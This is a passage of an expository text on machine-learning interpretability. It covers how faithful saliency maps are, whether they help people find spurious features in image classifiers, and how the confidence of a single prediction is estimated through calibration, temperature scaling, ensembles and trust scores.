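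A bad ROAR score does not prove that a map is unfaithful, because the test measures the accuracy of new networks rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises boats by a photographer's watermark, and a faithful map highlights the watermark. A new network trained without the watermark can learn to recognise the boats themselves, so accuracy barely falls and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

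A good ROAR score can also mislead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps without using the network or the data. This cannot add information about the network, yet it often raised the score. They found that the test favours blurry maps, and saw the same pattern in ROAD, a later version that replaces pixels less conspicuously. Consistent with this, Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

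Deletion without retraining remains common because it takes much less computation. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order reduced confidence about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. Randomising the network's upper layers also made the maps nearly uniform. The safer conclusion from the deletion result is that the highlighted region matters more than randomly chosen pixels do, although the paper treats the result as confirmation that the network relies on that region. Always deleting the middle of the picture, where the hand is likely to be, would have been a stronger baseline than random deletion.

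Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for different measurements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the loss when the top-ranked parts are removed, the loss when only those parts remain, and whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients pass the last test by construction, so we learn nothing new about them by checking it.

Some recent methods train a network to produce maps that score well on such measures. *DeepFaith* (2025) brings ten of these measures under one framework and shows that, under certain conditions, a single map can be the best possible on all ten. But this holds only for a fixed way of altering the input; in the running example, no ranking is best for both replacement values. *Learn to Rank* (2026) provides better evidence because it tests its maps on measures outside its training objective. However, one of those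 tests compares the maps with object outlines, and a faithful map would fail it if the network had relied on the background.

### Changes that affect the map but not the prediction

Programmers may store the same picture in different ways, for example with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that receive the same pictures stored in different ways. If m is the constant added to every input, changing the bias of a first-layer neuron with weights w from b to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. Both networks then have the same weights, neuron outputs, predictions and gradients.

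We can do the same to the running example by subtracting 1 from both inputs. N11 needs no correction, because it depends on the difference between the inputs, and N12 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2). The input (3, 1) is now (2, 0), and y1 is still 0.2. The gradient is still (0.3, −0.7), but gradient times input changes from (0.9, −0.7) to (0.6, 0). The second input now seems to have no influence, although the network computes the same output as before.

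Integrated gradients change to (0.4, 0) if the baseline stays at (0, 0), but remain (0.9, −0.7) if it moves to (−1, −1) along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits. The maps stayed identical when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, which moved with the data, but changed when the baseline was zeros. When they added not a single number but a chequered pattern to every image, the darkest-value baseline no longer compensated for the shift, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

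After the shift, a baseline of zeros represents a different picture, so the method is making a different comparison. A user who sees only the finished map cannot tell that the comparison has changed.

Small changes to the image itself can have a similar effect. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes that people cannot see and that alter the map but not the label. They found such changes for gradients, integrated gradients and a third method, on both small and large photographs. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) compares this with ordinary adversarial examples, which push an image across the boundary between two labels. An attack on the map instead moves the image along the boundary without crossing it.

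In the running example, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5) at (1, −1.01) and (0.3, −0.7) at (1, −0.99), because N12 switches on between them. The network assigns label 1 at both points, and y1 changes only from 1.005 to 0.993. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measures stability by comparing changes in the map with changes in the output. This map is very unstable by that measure, yet it is exactly right at each point. An unstable map of a photograph can therefore be faithful, but it may not apply to another photograph that looks identical.

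People can also train a network to produce misleading maps, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

### The impossibility theorems

Users often want to know how changing one input would change the output. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether saliency scores can answer such questions.

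The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the property described earlier for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may be an average over many inputs. Linearity means that if a network just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

When a network has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's score. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at x = 3. The score must be 1, whatever the network does in between. The output might rise steadily, in which case raising x further would probably raise it more. Or it might climb to 2 at x = 2 and be falling at x = 3, in which case raising x slightly would lower it.

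The general result requires that the input in question can vary and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also requires a set of possible networks rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last requirement if the behaviour near the input is itself piecewise linear.

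Bilodeau and colleagues then show that, for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, two networks exist that differ in exactly this way and have the same score. Any rule that uses only the score to choose between the behaviours must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks with the first behaviour, that the rule identifies that behaviour correctly. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for networks with the second behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

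In the running example, an input can score zero and still affect the output. With (0, 1) as the baseline and (1.25, 1) as the input, y1 is −0.1 at both points. Because x2 is also the same at both points, integrated gradients and SHAP give it a score of zero, and completeness means that x1 must score zero too. But the gradient at (1.25, 1) is (0.4, −0.6), and raising x1 to 3 changes the label from 2 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues found a published study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the outcome.

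The theorem describes the worst case, and the networks people actually train may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, each image question concerned a single pixel, while users usually look at whole regions, and the experiment doesn't show how well maps answer questions about regions.

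*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in attribution scores for language models. It examined 116 features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from a model's internal state, and compared each feature's score with the effect of changing that feature directly. The size of the SHAP and integrated gradients scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect, but the signs of the scores barely predicted its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

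### Asking the network directly

The theorems leave open other ways to answer a user's question. For very small changes to an input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. In the running example, evaluating the network at (3, 1) is enough to show that x1 matters at (1.25, 1), despite its score of zero.

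They also calculate how many runs are necessary. Suppose one input can move by up to δ, an effect on the output matters if it is at least ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. After n runs at random points, a simple test never reports an effect where none exists, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. This is feasible for a small classifier, but testing a watermark that covers thousands of pixels would require a narrower question, such as whether the output changes when the whole watermark disappears.

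## Whether saliency maps help people find faults

A saliency map can help a developer choose the right experiment even if it only partly explains the network. If the map highlights a watermark, the developer can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. Many faults found this way involve a spurious feature, which accompanies a label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. A network that relies on such a feature may do well on test images from the same source but fail on images from elsewhere.

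### Spurious features that maps helped to find

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

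The deep network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Two experiments confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, though the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier changed its label from car to horse.

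Examining maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts them into groups. It shrinks all the maps to the same size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. It computes the matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. If the maps form c completely separate groups, c of the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that characterise its structure) are zero. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the program estimates the number of groups by looking for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

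The program found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. One showed horses with riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

The program also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they examined its maps by eye. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the image. The software had made the pictures square by repeating their edge pixels, which gave most aeroplane pictures strips of plain blue. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

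DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in several published systems, the positive and negative training images came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, so the researchers had reason to suspect a spurious feature before they looked at any maps.

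The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the effect of these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the odds too.

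Testing at a new hospital can miss such faults. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patients' positions between positive and negative images in the Spanish data. A network that relied on it could therefore keep some of its accuracy there without detecting the disease.

### Clustering the heatmaps of failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a tool that clusters only the images on which a network fails. HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score every neuron in each layer, which gives one heatmap per layer for each of these images. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists of scores.

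HUDD starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union is least spread out. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which more splitting would barely reduce the spread, and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at about five images from each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common. For a network that estimates which way a driver's head is turned, HUDD sorted 1,580 failures into 17 clusters, so the engineer would look at 85 images.

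In one cluster from a gaze detector, the pupils were barely visible. In another, the eyes looked straight ahead, a direction the developers had not provided a label for.

To check the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues used images from simulators, which record the settings behind each image. For each setting, they calculated how much less it varied within a cluster than among all the failures:

reduction = 1 − (variance in the cluster) / (variance among all failing images)

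They also listed values at which they expected errors, such as a head turned fully to one side or a gaze angle on the border between two labels. A cluster passed if one of these settings had a reduction of at least 0.5 and an average close to a listed value. Fifteen of 17 clusters passed for head position, 13 of 15 for gaze, and 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes.

These results show that most clusters match a plausible cause. To confirm the cause, an engineer would have to change that setting while keeping the others fixed. The check also left out a fourth network, which locates points on the face, because the researchers could not list dangerous values for it in advance. Some clusters shared a feature that no setting recorded, such as visible white teeth.

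HUDD also leaves out every image that the network handled correctly. A cluster of forty failures with the driver's head turned left might come from fifty images of that pose or from five thousand, so the cluster doesn't show how often the network fails on that pose.

Images can also end up in the same cluster for the wrong reason. HUDD passes relevance back through positive weights only. When the running example wrongly assigns label 2, N22 is on, and N12 is the only neuron with a positive weight into it. N12 therefore receives the whole score y2:

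| Failing input | Result | Relevance of N11 | Relevance of N12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Label 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (5, 4) | Label 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | Label 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (6.5, 3.5) | Tie | 0 | 0 |

With two clusters, (0.4, 0.3) is grouped with the tie because their heatmaps are almost equal. But (0.4, 0.3) is (4, 3) divided by ten, and the network fails on those two inputs for the same reason. HUDD rescales its heatmaps before comparing them, but it uses the same scale for every image, so the grouping doesn't change.

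The clusters also help to choose new training images. Retraining with HUDD's selection raised the head-position network's accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%, but the better of two baselines that didn't use this selection reached 66.7%. Across six networks, HUDD beat the better baseline by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more training images.

The same research group later found a better basis for clustering than heatmaps. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 methods on failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera. The best method uses a separate network, trained on ordinary photographs, to describe each image, then groups images with similar descriptions. With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images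 in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes.

### Planted features

Successful discoveries don't show how often saliency maps miss a spurious feature, because people can't report faults they don't notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted the faults themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag or a striped pattern to the training images for one label, or blurred those images' backgrounds.

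They then checked what each network had learned by adding the feature to images that the network had given other labels. They counted a network as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted label, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

When an image contained the tag, the defective networks' maps usually highlighted it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the normal networks' maps had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though these networks did not rely on the tag, so a user could easily conclude that a normal network was defective. These figures use the structural similarity index, which Binder and colleagues criticised, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

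*Feature salience* (2026) claims more broadly that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. This fits the false alarms and the randomisation tests in which some maps kept the outlines of the image.

A saliency map can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it, so a user who doesn't suspect the tag may examine many maps without seeing any sign of the fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even in images that contained it.

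Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answers.

| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
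| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a label depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This is right if an effective method must lead people to reject the defective network. However, the median fell from 4 to 3 when people saw saliency maps, so the maps may have made them more cautious. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be effective even when the user doesn't know the spurious feature.

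For features such as blur, it may be better to test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If the sharpness network can distinguish COVID-positive from COVID-negative images, other networks could use sharpness as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Someone still has to think of the property to test, and a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a particular network uses it.

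### Predicting the output on new images

People who understand how a network makes its decisions should be able to predict its output on images they haven't seen. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people do this, in an online experiment with 1,150 participants. During training, participants saw images with the network's predictions, and all but a baseline group also saw saliency maps. They then predicted the network's labels for new images, without maps. The researchers divided each map group's accuracy by the baseline group's, so a ratio above 1 means that the maps helped.

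Another group received maps that did not depend on the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this checks whether people try harder just because they receive an explanation.

The three tasks each had two possible answers. The first used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier trained a similar classifier, which predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture. The second task used leaves that most people can't tell apart, and the third used photographs from ImageNet, half of which the network had misclassified.

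| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last session of the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the network's label correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the baseline group. On ImageNet, where the aim was to understand the network's mistakes, no method improved on the baseline, and Grad-CAM had the lowest ratio. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted which maps would help people.

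The results probably differ because viewers could solve the husky task just by seeing where the map highlighted the image. If it highlights the background instead of the animal, a viewer can guess that the background matters. But when a network mislabels a photograph and the map highlights the main object, the viewer still doesn't know what went wrong.

Rudin gives an extreme example of this problem in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" is essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

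In the running example, a map that drops the gradients' signs is the same for both labels. Because y2 = −y1, the gradients at (3, 1) are (0.3, −0.7) for label 1 and (−0.3, 0.7) for label 2, so the map shows (0.3, 0.7) for both. Keeping the signs would distinguish the labels here, but a viewer could not tell from the signs alone whether Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier responded to snow or to any light ground. A tester could find out by replacing the snow with pale sand.

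### Maps in medical reading

In medicine, researchers often check whether a map highlights what a doctor would mark. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps of 912 scans with radiologists' outlines of the tumours. On average, the area shared by the map and the outline was 72% of the total area they covered. Three radiologists also read the scans, first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

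The radiologists read the same scans twice in a fixed order, so practice may partly explain why they did better the second time. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same design. The experiment also measured how well doctors diagnose with the maps, not whether they can tell when the network is wrong. As in the comparison with object outlines, a faithful map gets a lower overlap score if the network relied on something else.

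Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from correctly classified images, so the review did not test whether heatmaps help doctors recognise errors. The clinicians noticed that nine maps highlighted artefacts. These would be useful to investigate, since a network can give the right answer for a bad reason.

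### From a map to a class of situations

Saliency maps have been most useful for forming hypotheses when the spurious feature was visible, occupied a particular part of the image and was clearly irrelevant to the task. The user also had to examine images that contained the feature. Clustering many maps makes it more likely that they will, as the aeroplane borders illustrate, but people still have to recognise what the maps in a cluster have in common.

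Even an exact map can suggest both a true and a false generalisation, and nothing in the map shows which is true. The gradient map at (3, 1) suggests that raising x1 always helps label 1, which, as we saw, is wrong at (0, 1). It also suggests that raising x2 never helps label 1, which is right for every input because the gradient for x2 is zero or negative in all six activation patterns.

An image classifier has far too many activation patterns to list, so a tester has to experiment on a sample. Suppose the claim is that a copyright tag makes the classifier label cars as horses. Pasting the tag onto one photograph of a sports car can prove that this happens, but measuring how often it happens requires a representative sample of car photographs. The tester can paste the tag onto one copy of each photograph and a different mark of the same size onto another, then compare how often the label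 changes to "horse". The measured frequency applies to photographs like those in the sample, and it may not hold for a different tag or for a tag in another corner. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar rate, without the second mark, to decide which of their networks were defective.

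## How confidence in a single prediction is estimated

A failure rate describes many predictions, but a doctor reading a scan has to decide whether to rely on a single one. A confidence score for that prediction should help. A hospital can send low-scoring predictions to a doctor, and a car can rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's score is low.

A confidence score can rank predictions, so that right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also work as a probability, which is the frequency claim described in the first section. These uses need separate tests because some scores work well for one and badly for the other.

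### Softmax probability

The simplest confidence score is the softmax output for the predicted label, which requires no extra computation. In the running example, y1 is 0.2 at (3, 1) and −0.2 at (4, 3), so the softmax gives the predicted label 0.599 in both cases. Under the rule that x1 > x2 requires label 1, the first prediction is right and the second is wrong.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured how well this score ranks predictions. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for random scores.

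| Task | Predictions that were wrong | AUROC | Average score of the wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| Small photographs, 10 labels | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 labels | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |

The ranking is good, but it still produces false alarms when errors are rare. The digit classifier made about 58 right predictions for each wrong one, and averaged over possible cut-offs, only about 48% of the predictions flagged as errors were wrong. Even so, the softmax score has been hard for later methods to beat, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still treats it as a serious baseline.

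The last column alone can't establish that softmax outputs are misleading as probabilities, though Hendrycks and Gimpel take it as evidence that they are. If a digit classifier gave every prediction a score of 98.3% and 98.3% of its predictions were right, its scores would be accurate probabilities, even though its wrong predictions would also have an average score of 98.3%. To test whether scores work as probabilities, we have to compare each score with the accuracy of all the predictions that received it.

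### Calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, a share p of the predictions with that score are right:

P(prediction is right | score = p) = p

Few predictions have exactly the same score, so testers group similar scores into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise the result with the expected calibration error (ECE):

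ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the total number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of predictions in that bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence score.

Suppose the running example meets 100 inputs, all with x1 > x2, so that label 1 is always correct:

| Input | Copies | Predicted label | Score | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
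| (1, −2) | 40 | 1 | 0.953 | Yes |
| (30, 22.5) | 10 | 2 | 0.953 | No |
| (3, 1) | 30 | 1 | 0.599 | Yes |
| (4, 3) | 20 | 2 | 0.599 | No |

With two labels, the winning score is never below 0.5, so two bins are enough here:

| Bin | Predictions | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 50 | 0.599 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.953 | 0.80 | 0.153 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.153 = 0.077, or 7.7%. The network is well calibrated in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. Because the average can be small even when one bin has a large gap, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 15.3% here.

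A low ECE does not make a score useful for finding errors. The network is right on 70 of the 100 inputs, so a program that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not show which predictions to check first.

Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the average confidence score of a five-layer network was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. In further experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider.

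Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Once a network gets almost every training example right, training can still lower this quantity by making the probabilities more extreme. In one run, the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, but the objective got worse on test images and the network's probabilities became less reliable. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other researchers have confirmed some of these findings.

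### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues' preferred remedy divides all the label scores z by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

Raising the temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it below 1 makes them less even. The developer keeps the network's weights fixed and chooses the T that minimises the training objective on labelled examples held back from training.

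For the 100 inputs above, the best temperature is about 2.1. It lowers the score in the upper bin from 0.953 to 0.807, close to the accuracy of 0.80. But it also lowers the score in the lower bin from 0.599 to 0.548, further from the accuracy of 0.60, so a single temperature can't correct both bins. The ECE still falls from 7.7% to 3.0%.

Guo and colleagues compared this method with several others. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on the held-back examples. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of label scores by a matrix of adjustable numbers and adds a constant for each label. The table gives the ECE before and after each method.

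| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 2.66% | 25.49% |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 6.48% | 13.24% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.36% | Did not converge |
| 50 layers, car models | 4.30% | 2.35% | 1.74% | 10.50% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.75% | 1.58% |

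With 100 labels, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to adjust and only 5,000 held-back images to learn them from, so it overfits those images. In Guo and colleagues' results, another method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for five of the fifteen image classifiers, though never by much. They therefore overstate their results slightly when they write that temperature scaling did better than every other method on images.

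Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number, T, keeps the largest one largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also describe how the method fails when the network gets every held-back example right: the objective keeps improving as T approaches zero, and the confidence in every prediction approaches 1. With a small calibration set, the network can get every example right by luck. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this failure.

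With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores and dividing by T shrinks every gap in the same proportion. On the 100 inputs, the AUROC is 62% both before and after scaling, counting ties as half, so scaling does not help a developer find more of the errors.

With three labels, changing the temperature T can change how inputs rank by confidence. At T = 1, an input with label scores (2, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.79, and one with (1, 0, −8) has 0.73. At T = 2, they have 0.58 and 0.62, so the second ranks higher. The first input has two other labels with scores fairly close to the top one, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both.

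### Agreement among several networks

The softmax score and its rescaled versions use only one network's output. A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used to estimate uncertainty in 2016, averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree, the average is less extreme.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, avoids the heavy computation of training many networks by using only one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Gal and Ghahramani keep switching neurons off after training, run the network repeatedly on the same input, and treat the resulting networks as a sample of those that training might have produced.

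We can try both on the running example. For the ensemble, we add the altered network from the first section, in which N12 has no effect and label 1 wins whenever x1 > x2. For dropout, we switch N11 and N12 off independently with a probability of one half, which gives four equally likely networks. (Standard software also rescales the remaining outputs, which we leave out.)

| Input | Original network | Ensemble of two | Dropout |
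|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | Label 1, 0.95 | Label 1, 0.95 | Label 1, 0.73 |
| (3, 1) | Label 1, 0.60 | Label 1, 0.74 | Label 1, 0.57 |
| (4, 3) | Label 2, 0.60 | Label 1, 0.57 | Label 2, 0.54 |
| (30, 22.5) | Label 2, 0.95 | Label 1, 0.52 | Label 2, 0.61 |

The ensemble corrects both wrong labels and gives them the lowest scores. However, we chose a second network that we knew was right. If both networks had learned the same mistake, as networks trained on the same data often do, the average would have stayed high. Dropout reduces the score of the wrong answer at (30, 22.5) from 0.95 to 0.61, which is still higher than the score of the right answer at (3, 1). This network was trained without dropout, so the comparison is a little unfair to the method.

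An average also does not show why a score is low. Two networks that both return 0.5 have the same average as one that returns 0.99 and one that returns 0.01. The input may be ambiguous if both return 0.5, whereas more training data might resolve the disagreement between networks that return 0.99 and 0.01.

### The trust score

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) check a prediction against labelled training examples instead of other networks. The prediction is suspect if the input lies much closer to examples of another label than to examples of the predicted label.

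The method first removes unusual training examples. For each label, it measures the distance from every example to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and drops the share α of examples for which this distance is largest. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by testing several values on the training data. The trust score for a new input is then

(distance to the nearest remaining example of any other label) / (distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted label)

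Suppose the example with label 1 nearest to the point (4, 3) is (6, 3), at a distance of 2, and the nearest with label 2 is (4, 7), at a distance of 4. A classifier that correctly predicted label 1 would get a trust score of 4 / 2 = 2. The classifier in the running example predicts label 2, so its score is 2 / 4 = 0.5, which suggests the prediction may be wrong.

Without the first step, one mislabelled example could reverse this result. If someone had mislabelled the point (4.1, 3) as 2, the distance to label 2 would be 0.1 and the wrong prediction would get a trust score of 20. The first step would probably remove that point because the other examples with label 2 are far from it.

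Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small datasets with three types of classifier. They ranked the test predictions by trust score and checked how many were right above each cut-off and how many were wrong below it. The trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence across these datasets and classifiers. It also did better than a version that ignores the classifier's prediction and compares only the distances to the two nearest labels. The trust score's advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy.

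On larger image sets, the trust score brought little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. For images, they computed distances from the outputs of the network's later layers instead of from pixels, and skipped removing unusual examples to save time. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that combines an input's neighbours with the classifier's own output.

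The paper also proves that some trust scores show whether the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable label for an input. The proof assumes that one label is more probable than another if the input's distance to the first label's dense region is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the second's. With γ = 0.2 and enough training data, a trust score clearly below 0.8 means that the network disagrees with the ideal classifier, and one clearly above 1.25 means that they agree. Scores in between carry no guarantee.

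A prediction can agree with the ideal classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of the patients with a certain scan have a disease, the ideal classifier predicts the disease every time and is wrong for 40% of them. The trust score could still be high. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, but that the theorem does not guarantee it will predict errors.

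In the published NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer objected to the word "trust" because the method doesn't take into account the people who would do the trusting. The reviewer also pointed out that a score in the 90th percentile doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and raised a lesser concern that the results seem to depend heavily on the space in which the method measures distance.

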